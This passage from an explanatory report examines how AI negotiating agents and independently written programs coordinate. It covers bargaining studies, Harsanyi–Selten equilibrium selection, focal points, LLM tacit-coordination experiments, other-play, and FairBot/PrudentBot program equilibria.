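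The platform that hosts a negotiation can also limit which models the parties may use. Madmon and Tennenholtz used data on bargaining between 13 models to calculate which models two self-interested parties would pick. In their calculation, limiting both parties to Google's Gemini models raised the parties' combined payoff by about 11%. The platform also had to exclude one older Gemini model, because otherwise both parties might choose it and end up worse off than with no limits. The calculation counts only the two parties' payoffs, not what Google would gain from the restriction.

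### When one side has the weaker agent

A scheme that looks neutral may still favour the party with the better negotiator. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then negotiated without human involvement in four parallel markets, one of which determined the real exchanges. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

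In the mixed markets, participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than participants with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller. The price comparison covers only completed deals, so some of the gap may reflect Opus finding better opportunities.

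The participants barely noticed the difference, rating the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales. A user with a weak agent may therefore not notice the loss, and may not be able to fix it with better instructions.

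Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured similar gaps in *The Automated but Risky Game*, using nine models and 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Compared with having the strong model DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average price by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller with one lowered it by 7% to 14%. These figures cover only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was already old at the time.

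Newer models still show a gap between stronger and weaker ones. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2% of the gains when negotiating with a GPT-5.2 seller. When the two models swapped roles, the GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3%. In 19.2% of negotiations between copies of the same low-tier model, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, despite instructions to refuse such contracts. This happened in 0.6% of negotiations with mid-tier models and never with the strongest ones.

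An agent that knows more than its counterpart does not necessarily get a larger share of the gains. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports tests of five models in which one side knew something the other did not. For all five models, the informed side got the smaller share, whether it was the buyer or the seller. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found one possible reason in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents accurately worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get a better deal, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

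*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for unequal agents: a basic service that gives everyone an adequate agent, and a system of credentials that lets an agent deal only with others of similar ability. But matching agents by ability would not be enough to equalize the split. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from different companies, a Gemini buyer took 79% of the gains against a Qwen seller. With the roles reversed, the Qwen buyer took 61%.

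## Selecting a scheme by payoff and risk dominance

Two developers who have never spoken could choose the same scheme if each worked out, from the payoffs alone, which one they should both use. The most complete attempt at such a method is *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1988), which picks exactly one equilibrium for every game in which players can't make binding agreements.

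In the survey *Strategic equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) traces the theory to three demands. It must recommend a single strategy to each player, no player may gain by departing from the recommendation, and it must work for every game, whatever the context. The recommendations can depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on history or reputation, so players in identical positions must get identical recommendations.

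### Schemes H and L

Suppose two developers each adopt scheme H or scheme L. H is better if both use it, but L loses less in a mismatch.

| | Second developer adopts H | Second developer adopts L |
|---|---|---|
| First developer adopts H | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| First developer adopts L | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Sharing H and sharing L are both equilibria. Sharing H is payoff-dominant, because it gives both developers more than sharing L does. But a developer can't be sure what the other will do. If the other adopts H with probability q, the expected payoff is 4q from H and 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q from L. H is the better choice only if q is above 0.6.

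Risk dominance compares what each player would lose by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A developer that leaves H while the other stays loses 4 − 2 = 2, and one that leaves L while the other stays loses 3 − 0 = 3. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses is risk-dominant. The products are 2 × 2 = 4 for H and 3 × 3 = 9 for L, so L is risk-dominant although H has the higher payoff.

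If each developer's estimate of q is drawn at random between 0 and 1, both estimates favour H with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and both favour L with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. These probabilities are in the same ratio as the products, 4 and 9.

Harsanyi and Selten derived the measure from four axioms. One of them requires the verdict to depend only on which choice is best against each possible choice by the other player. If each developer got an extra 100 whenever the other adopted H, sharing H would pay 104 each and sharing L would still pay 3. L would remain risk-dominant, though, because the bonus doesn't depend on a developer's own choice and so leaves the 0.6 threshold unchanged.

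### The tracing procedure

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance through the tracing procedure, a model of how players might move from uncertainty to a shared expectation. In the H/L game it works as follows:

1. Each developer supposes that the other already knows whether the answer is H or L, and assigns some probability to H. It plans to adopt H if that probability is above 0.6.
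2. Neither developer knows the other's probability, so each treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each therefore expects the other to adopt H with probability 0.4.
3. At 0.4, H is worth 1.6 and L is worth 2.6, so both plan to adopt L.
4. The procedure gradually replaces the initial guess of 0.4 with the developers' actual plans. Since both plan to adopt L, the probability of H falls towards 0, and L remains the better choice throughout.

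The procedure ends with both developers adopting L, in agreement with the products.

### Which criterion comes first

In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, so their theory selects H. They assumed that rational players can count on each other to pursue an outcome that is better for everyone.

Payoff dominance is surprisingly hard to derive from individual rationality. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) describes two software companies choosing between two technical standards. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they share the better standard, 1 if they share the worse one, and 0 if they differ. Each company has a reason to choose the better standard only if it expects the other to do so. This reasoning is circular, which is why Harsanyi and Selten had to add payoff dominance as a separate axiom.

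The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talking beforehand may not help either. Suppose an L user got 3.5 instead of 2 when the other developer adopts H. A developer that intends to adopt L would then prefer the other to adopt H, because it would get 3.5 rather than 3. It would announce "we will adopt H" whatever it planned, so the announcement carries no information. This objection doesn't apply to the original table, where a developer that intends to adopt L wants the other to adopt L too and has no reason to announce H. Developers can check whether their own payoffs create this incentive to mislead before relying on an announcement.

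Harsanyi and Selten accepted Aumann's point and concluded that players can't be expected to reach the better equilibrium "unless, from the very beginning, payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept". For developers, this means they must already share a convention of choosing the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, instead proposed measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and estimating from this how likely each equilibrium is to emerge. The theory selects the least risky equilibrium without comparing payoffs between equilibria, so it favours L.

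Uncertainty about the payoffs gives another reason to choose L over H. Carlsson and van Damme analysed this kind of uncertainty in 1993, and their argument carries over to the H/L game. Suppose each developer gets x when both use L, and a developer using L gets x − 1 when the other uses H. Setting x = 3 gives the original table. Each developer runs its own test of L and estimates x with a small error.

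Whatever the other developer does, L is best if x is above 5 and H is best if x is below 0. A developer whose estimate of x is just under 5 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's estimate is higher. The other is therefore quite likely to adopt L, so L is the better choice here too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower estimates, and so on down to 2.5, where the other developer is equally likely to adopt either scheme and H and L are equally good. Similar reasoning upwards from 0 makes H the better choice for estimates below 2.5. At x = 3, both developers should therefore adopt L, even if both are almost certain that sharing H would pay more. Risk dominance gives the same cut-off of 2.5.

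The two approaches give different thresholds when there are more than two developers. Suppose a scheme pays 1 to each of n developers if all of them adopt it and nothing to its users otherwise, while a safe alternative always pays x. With two developers, both approaches favour the joint scheme if x is below 0.5. With ten, Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance favours it only if x is below about 0.18, and the approach based on uncertain payoffs only if x is below 0.1. Under either approach, a scheme that needs all ten developers must therefore pay far more than the alternative to be selected.

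### When developers prefer different schemes

Payoff dominance can't select a scheme in the B/S example because the developers prefer different schemes. Risk dominance gives both schemes a score of 4, so it produces a tie, as the Nash rule does without a shared coin.

The two rules agree whenever mismatched choices give both developers a payoff of zero. In that case, a developer that deviates from an equilibrium loses its whole payoff, so the product of the deviation losses equals the product of the payoffs. If the first developer's payoff from B were 5 instead of 4, both rules would select B.

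Harsanyi and Selten's theory departs from the Nash rule when a player can walk away. They applied it to two players dividing a dollar, one of whom could instead take α dollars elsewhere. That player gets √α dollars or half the dollar, whichever is larger. An alternative worth $0.16 therefore leaves the player's share at $0.50, and one worth $0.36 raises it to $0.60. Under the Nash rule, with the alternative as the disagreement point, an alternative worth $0.16 would raise the share to $0.58.

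The choice of message format described by Madmon and Tennenholtz is another tie. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Second party uses free-form language | Second party uses a fixed structure |
|---|---|---|
| First party uses free-form language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| First party uses a fixed structure | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

The first party loses 7 by leaving the free-form equilibrium, and the second loses 5. For the structured equilibrium, the losses are 5 and 7. The product of the two losses is therefore 35 for each equilibrium. The parties' positions are symmetric, so a theory that treats them alike can't select either party's preferred equilibrium.

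In the remaining equilibrium, both parties choose at random. The first party uses free-form language with probability 7/12 and the second with probability 5/12. These probabilities make each party indifferent between the formats. For example, the second party expects 3 × 7/12 − 2 × 5/12 = 11/12 from free-form language, and 5 × 5/12 − 2 × 7/12 = 11/12 from the fixed structure.

The formats match only 49% of the time, and the parties' total expected payoff is 11/6, compared with 8 when they match. Each party gets 11/12, less than a third of the 3 it would get by accepting the other's preference. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects this equilibrium because it must give a single answer that depends only on the payoffs. A shared coin toss or a payment scheme could do much better, but the parties would have to arrange it first.

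The B/S example leads to the same difficulty. Halving the first developer's payoffs makes the game symmetric without changing either developer's best choices. The theory's solution is therefore for the first developer to choose B with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Their choices then match 4/9 of the time, and their expected payoffs are 4/3 and 2/3 respectively. Both would do better if they both used B or both used S.

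A small asymmetry breaks the tie, but the result may not seem fair. If the second party in the format game lost 4 instead of 2 from a mismatch, the products would be 7 × 7 = 49 for free-form language and 5 × 9 = 45 for the fixed structure. Risk dominance would then select free-form language, which is worse for the second party, because that party has more to lose from a mismatch.

### What people choose

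People almost always choose the better option when it carries no extra risk. In the example of the two software companies, Pulford and colleagues report that more than 96% of experimental subjects choose the better standard.

The best-known evidence of failure comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each student in a group of 14 to 16 chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each earned $0.60, plus $0.20 for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 for every unit of their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

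Every level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, and level 7 is payoff-dominant. But *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72% of the students had reached level 1 within ten rounds. Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, so choosing level 7 carried no risk. At first 84% chose level 7, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% reached level 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood that level 7 was best for the group but didn't trust everyone else to choose it.

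A simple calculation suggests why. If the others choose only 1 or 7, level 7 has a higher expected payoff than level 1 when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. A single partner must therefore be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 14 partners choosing independently must be more than about 95% likely to do so.

In *Risk Dominance and Coordination Failures in Static Games*, Straub (1995) tested two-player games and concluded that coordination fails only when the risk-dominant equilibrium pays less than the other one, as in the H/L game. Even then, players sometimes coordinate on the higher-paying equilibrium. But Straub had only ten people in each of five games, and later experiments don't fully support the conclusion.

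*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data on 970 people from eight experiments, including Straub's. It also reports a new experiment in which 70 people played 16 games in every round, with a different partner each time. The paper measures the highest probability of the other player choosing the safe option at which the higher-paying option is still worth choosing. In the H/L game this probability is 0.4. If it is above 0.5, the higher-paying option is also risk-dominant.

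| Doubt the higher-paying option withstands | Chose it in round 1 | Chose it in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.385 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.62 | 73% | 91% |
| 0.765 | 84% | 97% |

Neither criterion predicts these choices by itself. The higher-paying option was risk-dominant in the 0.53 game, yet most people had abandoned it by round 15. It did better in the 0.20 game, where it was not risk-dominant. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes a game in which only half the subjects chose the equilibrium that both criteria favoured. Still, the higher-paying option generally did better when it remained the better choice despite more doubt that others would choose it.

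Choices also depended on whether people played other games. In the 0.385 game, the closest to the H/L example, the share choosing the higher-paying option fell from 47% to 20% when people played it alongside 15 others. When another group played only that game, the share rose with experience. The payoffs were identical, so payoffs alone cannot explain the difference. Dal Bó and colleagues also paid some players in a way meant to remove the effect of risk aversion, but this made little difference.

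However, risk-based theories may work better as advice for someone facing human players than as descriptions of those players' behavior. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, found that the best reply to how people played was close to the strategy given by the theory of uncertain payoffs.

### Developers who have not agreed on a theory

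Suppose the first developer follows Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory and the second follows Harsanyi's 1995 theory. The first adopts H and gets 0, and the second adopts L and gets 2. Each would have got 4 if both had followed the older theory, or 3 if both had followed the newer one. These are the payoffs of the H/L game, so choosing a theory poses the same problem as choosing between H and L.

Developers who agree on the theory may still choose different schemes, because they can describe the same situation differently. Van Damme shows that listing one option twice can change the result of Harsanyi and Selten's theory. With three or more schemes, risk dominance can also form a cycle, in which each scheme beats one of the others and loses to another. The developers then need the same rule for breaking the cycle.

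They also have to agree on where the game begins. In the format game, suppose the first party turns down an existing deal worth 4 and negotiates instead. Many game theorists would infer that it is aiming for 5 and will use free-form language, since the fixed structure would give it only 3. The second party should then use free-form language too. Harsanyi and Selten's theory doesn't allow this inference. It analyses the choice of format by itself, recommends the random equilibrium, and treats the rejection of the deal as a mistake. If the first party relies on the inference and the second follows the theory, the first gives up 4 for an expected payoff of 11/12.

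A developer with good evidence about which scheme its partners are likely to use doesn't need a selection theory. If 70% of likely partners use H, the expected payoff is 2.8 from H and 2.3 from L, so H is the better choice regardless of which scheme payoff dominance or risk dominance favours.

Developers can also change the payoffs so that the criteria agree. In the H/L game, H is risky because its user gets nothing in a mismatch. If better error handling raised that payoff from 0 to 1.5, the loss from leaving L would fall from 3 to 1.5. The products would then be 4 for H and 2.25 for L, making H both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. To prefer H, a developer would need only a 43% chance that the other adopts it, instead of 60%.

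## Selecting a scheme by salience or simplicity

We can't choose between the two wordings of CliqueBot, or between FairBot and PrudentBot, by payoff, because each program earns 3 against a copy of itself. People often break such ties using something that isn't in the payoff table, such as a name, a place or the order of a list.

### Focal points and conventions

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without communicating in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his best-known example, two people have to meet in New York but have not agreed on a time or place. Nearly everyone Schelling asked chose noon, and more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Each person picks it because they expect the other to expect them to pick it. Focal points depend on a shared background. Schelling's respondents lived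 in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there to New York run to Grand Central.

The philosopher David Lewis built on this work in *Convention* (1969). For Lewis, a regular way of acting is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. There must also be an alternative that would have worked about as well, as with driving on the left or the right. Defecting against an unconditional defector is not a convention, because it is the better choice whatever everyone else does.

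Lewis thought that people usually find an option salient because it worked last time. Developers whose systems have never interacted have no such history, though they may have read the same papers, which could serve as precedent instead. But Barasz and colleagues introduced both FairBot and PrudentBot in one paper, and although they preferred PrudentBot, a reader could take either as the precedent.

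### Is the simplest cooperative program focal?

Simplicity is an attractive focal point because developers can apply it independently. Each lists what a good program must do, finds the simplest program that does it, and expects the other developer to do the same. Two natural requirements are that the program cooperates with a copy of itself and that it is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

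If simplicity means short code, CliqueBot is a strong candidate, despite its dependence on exact wording.

Barasz and colleagues defined modal agents as programs that choose their moves based only on which statements about their opponents' moves are provable. This class excludes CliqueBot. A modal agent has rank 0 if, like FairBot, it checks only the opponent's move against the agent itself. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it also checks how the opponent would treat an unconditional defector. A modal agent treats two versions of an opponent's code the same way if they provably make the same moves. FairBots written in different programming languages therefore cooperate. They also cooperate when they search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that those systems share a strong enough core.

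The 2026 forum discussion *Is there only one FairBot?* began with the observation that three definitions of a cooperative program, from Barasz and colleagues, Vladimir Slepnev, and James Payor, happened to be equivalent.

CIMCIC is another example, if proofs can be of any length. It cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. The proof system can then verify from the code that CIMCIC cooperates, and so prove that the opponent cooperates, which is FairBot's condition. Conversely, any proof that the opponent cooperates also proves the implication that CIMCIC needs.

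The forum author asked whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A commenter, working with the AI model Claude, found that the answer depends on modal depth, the number of "there is a proof that" clauses nested inside one another. FairBot's condition, "there is a proof that my opponent cooperates", has depth 1.

At depth 1, the answer is yes. A rank-0 agent can face four situations: arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates, proves that it defects, proves neither, or is contradictory and proves both. Choosing a move for each situation gives 16 possible rules. An unexploitable rule must defect if arithmetic proves only that the opponent defects, and also if it proves neither, because the opponent might be defecting. This leaves four rules.

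| Rule | Against its own copy |
|---|---|
| Never cooperate | Defects |
| Cooperate only if arithmetic is contradictory | Defects |
| Cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates and arithmetic is not contradictory | Defects |
| Cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates (FairBot) | Cooperates |

Adding the seemingly harmless condition "and arithmetic is consistent" to FairBot's rule stops its copies from cooperating with each other. A proof that the copy cooperates would also prove that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

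The only agents at depth 0 are the unconditional cooperator, which is exploitable, and the unconditional defector. FairBot is therefore the only rank-0 agent that meets both requirements at the lowest depth where any agent can. This gives developers a good reason to expect one another to choose it.

At depth 2, an alternative to FairBot is the program "cooperate if there is a proof that there is a proof that my opponent cooperates", which I will call FairBot-2. It is also unexploitable and cooperates with a copy of itself.

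 FairBot and FairBot-2 cooperate with each other, but PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against FairBot-2.

When PrudentBot checks how its opponent would treat an unconditional defector, it can assume that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. That assumption is enough for FairBot. For FairBot-2, the system containing the assumption would have to prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot finds no proof and defects. FairBot-2 defects in return, and each gets 1 instead of 3. PrudentBot's developer could fix this by using a stronger system for the check. Barasz and colleagues note that this would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it exploitable.

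Requiring three or more nested proofs produces more competing schemes. Small differences between these schemes can matter, because Barasz and colleagues showed that if two modal agents behave differently against at least one modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other.

A program's simplicity also depends on the language it is written in. Another commenter proposed writing the agents in a language with a built-in "prove" command, which would make FairBot very short. Without that command, the developer would first have to write a theorem prover, and CliqueBot would be far shorter than FairBot. By a standard theorem, switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program for any task by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them. But that can be thousands of characters, enough to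 change how a few short programs rank by length.

Modal depth has a similar weakness, since it depends on the formal system in which a rule is written. For example, a FairBot might search for proofs in arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. Its rule has depth 1 in that stronger system but depth 2 when translated into ordinary arithmetic. The original PrudentBot defects against this FairBot too.

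Developers must also agree on the requirements. Suppose one of them wants a program that exploits unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues proved that no rank-0 agent can do this and also provably cooperate with FairBot. Such an agent's action depends only on whether its opponent provably cooperates with it, which doesn't distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator. This developer would need a program of higher rank, such as PrudentBot. The disagreement does no harm here, because FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other. In general, though, a search for simplicity can turn up many candidates, as Oesterheld's collection of short programs that cooperate with their own copies shows.

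### What people find salient

Salient labels help people coordinate most when nobody cares which option they settle on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that these labels often led people to coordinate when payoffs were equal, but lost much of their effect when payoffs differed even slightly.

Crawford and colleagues asked people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, one much more famous than the other. In the symmetric version, both players got the same amount if they matched. In an asymmetric version, matching paid one player $100 and the other $110, and who got more depended on the building. A player may choose the building that pays the other more, expecting the other to insist on the extra $10. If both do this, they choose different buildings.

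Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes increased coordination on the salient label when payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. In the B/S example, one scheme gives the first developer twice as much as the other scheme does, so a memorable name is unlikely to lead both developers to choose the same scheme, even when the stakes are high.

People can also miss a good focal point when payoffs are equal. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) gave students three cards, two naming American presidents and one naming a Chinese city. Two students each earned $5 if they picked the same card. They shuffled their cards first so that they couldn't coordinate on the order. Other students earned the $5 if both picked the card that was different from the other two. The table converts the published scores into the chance that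 two students match, which would be 33% if they chose at random.

| Cards | Students choosing the city | Chance of a match | Chance of a match when told to pick the different card |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 64% | 47% | 76% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 38% | 33% | 87% |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 22% | 34% | 65% |

The city was always the odd one out, but students mostly failed to use that fact when the presidents were famous. Developers choosing among several well-known schemes could make the same mistake. A one-sentence rule raised the chance of a match from 33% to 87% when the options were Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai.

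### What language models find salient

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to choose the same option from a list without communicating. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. A score of 1 means two answers match no more often than random choices would.

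| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam questions | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham questions | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

These scores compare models within one family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

Models and people also tended to choose different options. Given five years between 1978 and 2000, people guessing each other's choice mostly picked 2000, while many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number in the list. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while models tended to pick whichever option came first. Picking the first option fails if two agents see the list in different orders. More reasoning didn't help, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument before picking the first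 option. Models' scores rose to the human level or above when they were asked to answer as people from Nottingham would, but this method requires knowing which background the partner shares.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about independently developed systems. Its main test was a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, but a wall blocks Bob's view. The pair gains 10 if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Alice can signal without penalty by turning on a light or leaving it off, or can remove the wall for a penalty of 5. Either player can also end the game for a small payoff.

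The light could mean "cat" or "dog". If Bob shares Alice's convention with probability p and always guesses, signalling has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only if p is above 75%.

In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini found no inherent advantage in either convention but still decided that "on" usually means "cat". GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the natural convention.

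Hayler and colleagues also had five models from different developers write programs for the game. In self-play, where one program played both roles, the average score was a nearly perfect 9.75. In cross-play, which pairs separately produced programs, the average fell to 2.41 when the same model wrote both and to −0.51 when different models did. A developer who tested only in self-play would not have seen this drop.

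Many programs tried to match the signals and animals in order, but disagreed about the order. Some put "on" before "off" and paired "on" with the cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and paired "off" with the cat. Translation can cause the same problem, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Newer models were not reliably better. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%. With low effort, the rates were 0%, 26% and 6%, respectively.

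Salience did help programs coordinate in another game, a small version of the card game Hanabi with two equally good conventions. Programs from different models independently paired A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.53 out of 10, compared with 8 for the safe option. In the original version of the game, the only convention that always earned 10 paired A with 2 and C with 1. Some programs chose that convention for its payoff while others followed alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.48. A focal point can lower scores when it conflicts with the convention that has the highest payoff.

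Copies of one model can coordinate well. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), simulated robots chose destinations on a grid. When several wanted the same destination, each separately named the robot that should get it. The study covered seven models and 8,511 conflicts. All the robots agreed on the first attempt in 60.6% of conflicts with Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest rate, and in 99.0% with Gemma 4 12B, the highest. Five models exceeded 90%.

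However, the robots in each test all ran on the same model, knew this, and saw the payoffs from each possible agreement. They may have succeeded more because of those payoffs than because of salience, and their success doesn't show that models from different developers would agree. A fixed rule that the lowest-numbered robot wins would always produce agreement, but on average it slowed the teams down for all seven models.

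### Other-play and its successors

Agents trained in self-play can settle on any convention that works with their training partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Other-play randomly relabels the game for one partner during training, but only in ways that preserve the game's structure and payoffs. Training favors the strategy with the highest average score across the relabellings.

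In Cat & Dog, swapping the two animals leaves the game unchanged. A convention that uses the light to signal the animal earns 10 when the partners' labels agree and loses 10 when they don't, so it averages 0. Removing the wall earns 5 either way, so other-play selects it.

Hu and colleagues illustrated the idea with a game in which two players choose among ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. Other-play chooses the tenth lever because no other lever is interchangeable with it, and earns 0.9.

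The same reasoning counts against CliqueBot, which works only if developers make the same arbitrary choice of wording.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues showed in 2021 that several incompatible strategies can tie for best under other-play's objective. They added a tie-breaking rule, but developers would have to share that rule too. Other-play also requires developers to identify the game's symmetries. In 2025, Muglich and colleagues developed a way to learn a broader set of symmetries.

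Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. The moves then carry no hidden meaning, so the agent relies only on what they directly reveal. Methods like this can work very well in a fixed game. In full Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues put the best specialized methods above 24 points out of 25, experienced people above 20, and the strongest language-model agents around 15.

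Hayler and colleagues tried a simpler approach for language models, giving them all the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions and roles. With this instruction, all 16 pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in every Cat & Dog game. But in the small Hanabi game where alphabetical order had worked, the instruction lowered the average score between different models' programs from 9.53 to 7.10. It can also stop agents from developing a useful convention over repeated rounds. Developers still have to agree on the instruction, though one text can cover many games.

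### When a designer may rely on salience

A designer can work out how reliable a focal point needs to be. If a match yields m, a mismatch yields x and a safe alternative yields s, the focal option is better when the chance of a match exceeds (s − x)/(m − x). In Cat & Dog, this gives the 75% threshold. A designer who knows that 80% of likely partners read the light as "cat" should use that convention, for an expected payoff of 6. At 70%, the expected payoff is only 4, so removing the wall is better.

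The designer should use cross-play to estimate the chance that independent developers will choose the same scheme. Several teams, or models from several developers, can each choose a scheme separately, with the options listed in different orders and described in different languages. Agreement among copies of one model is useful evidence only if the system will interact with copies of that model.

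Salience is most reliable when the parties don't care which option they share, one option clearly stands out, and the payoffs don't favor a different one. It also works better for choosing a program's behavior than its exact text. If developers can exchange even one sentence beforehand, they should use it to state the rule.

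## Writing a program that accepts several schemes

A developer who can't predict which scheme a partner will use can write a program that works with several. One way is to have the program check only what the other program will do, regardless of the method that program uses. Another is to give it a list of acceptable schemes and have it look for one that the other program also accepts.

### Judging behavior or matching lists

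FairBot bases its choice on how its opponent will behave. Barasz and colleagues showed that it can cooperate with an opponent even when the two programs have no code in common, so it works with designs its developer has never seen. This is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides aim for the same outcome. In the joint project, a FairBot that aims for plan A still fails to cooperate with one that aims for plan B.

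Judging behavior also means analyzing the other program, which is hard to do reliably. Glass reports that the top finishers in the 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code, and that a successor tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. Some of the analysis can now be done by language models, which in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) wrote programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

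A list requires much less analysis, because the program only has to find the other program's list and compare it with its own:

```
my_list = [A, B]

play(other):
    their_list = the list published in other's code
    if there is no readable list:
        return fallback
    shared = schemes on both my_list and their_list
    if shared is empty:
        return fallback
    scheme = tie_break(shared)
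    return the move that scheme makes against other
```

The last line runs the chosen scheme in full, including its safeguards, because the other program could list FairBot and then always defect. If the chosen scheme is FairBot, the program still cooperates only after proving that the other program will.

CliqueBot can't go on such a list unchanged, because it compares whole programs, and two programs with different lists never have the same text. A modified version could compare only the text of the shared scheme, but it would also have to check that the other program actually runs that text.

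The two approaches also work together. If the other program publishes no list, the fallback can be FairBot instead of immediate defection. The program then cooperates with an ordinary FairBot that doesn't use lists.

### When two lists meet

The outcome depends on how many schemes the lists share.

| First program's list | Second program's list | Shared schemes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B, C | B | Both use B |
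| A | C | None | Both use their fallback |
| A, B | B, A | A and B | Depends on the tie-break |

The third case can fail even though both programs accept both schemes. Suppose A and B are the two plans for the joint project. Plan A pays the first company 4 and the second 2, plan B pays the reverse, and each company lists its favorite first. If each program takes the first shared entry on its own list, one follows plan A, the other follows plan B, and each company gets 1. If each program tosses its own coin to decide, they choose the same plan half the time and each company averages 2.

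If both programs use the same rule to choose among the schemes they share, they always choose the same one. Choosing the alphabetically first one gives the companies 4 and 2, but it also gives each company a reason to fight over the schemes' names. Choosing by a coin toss that both programs can see gives each company 3 on average.

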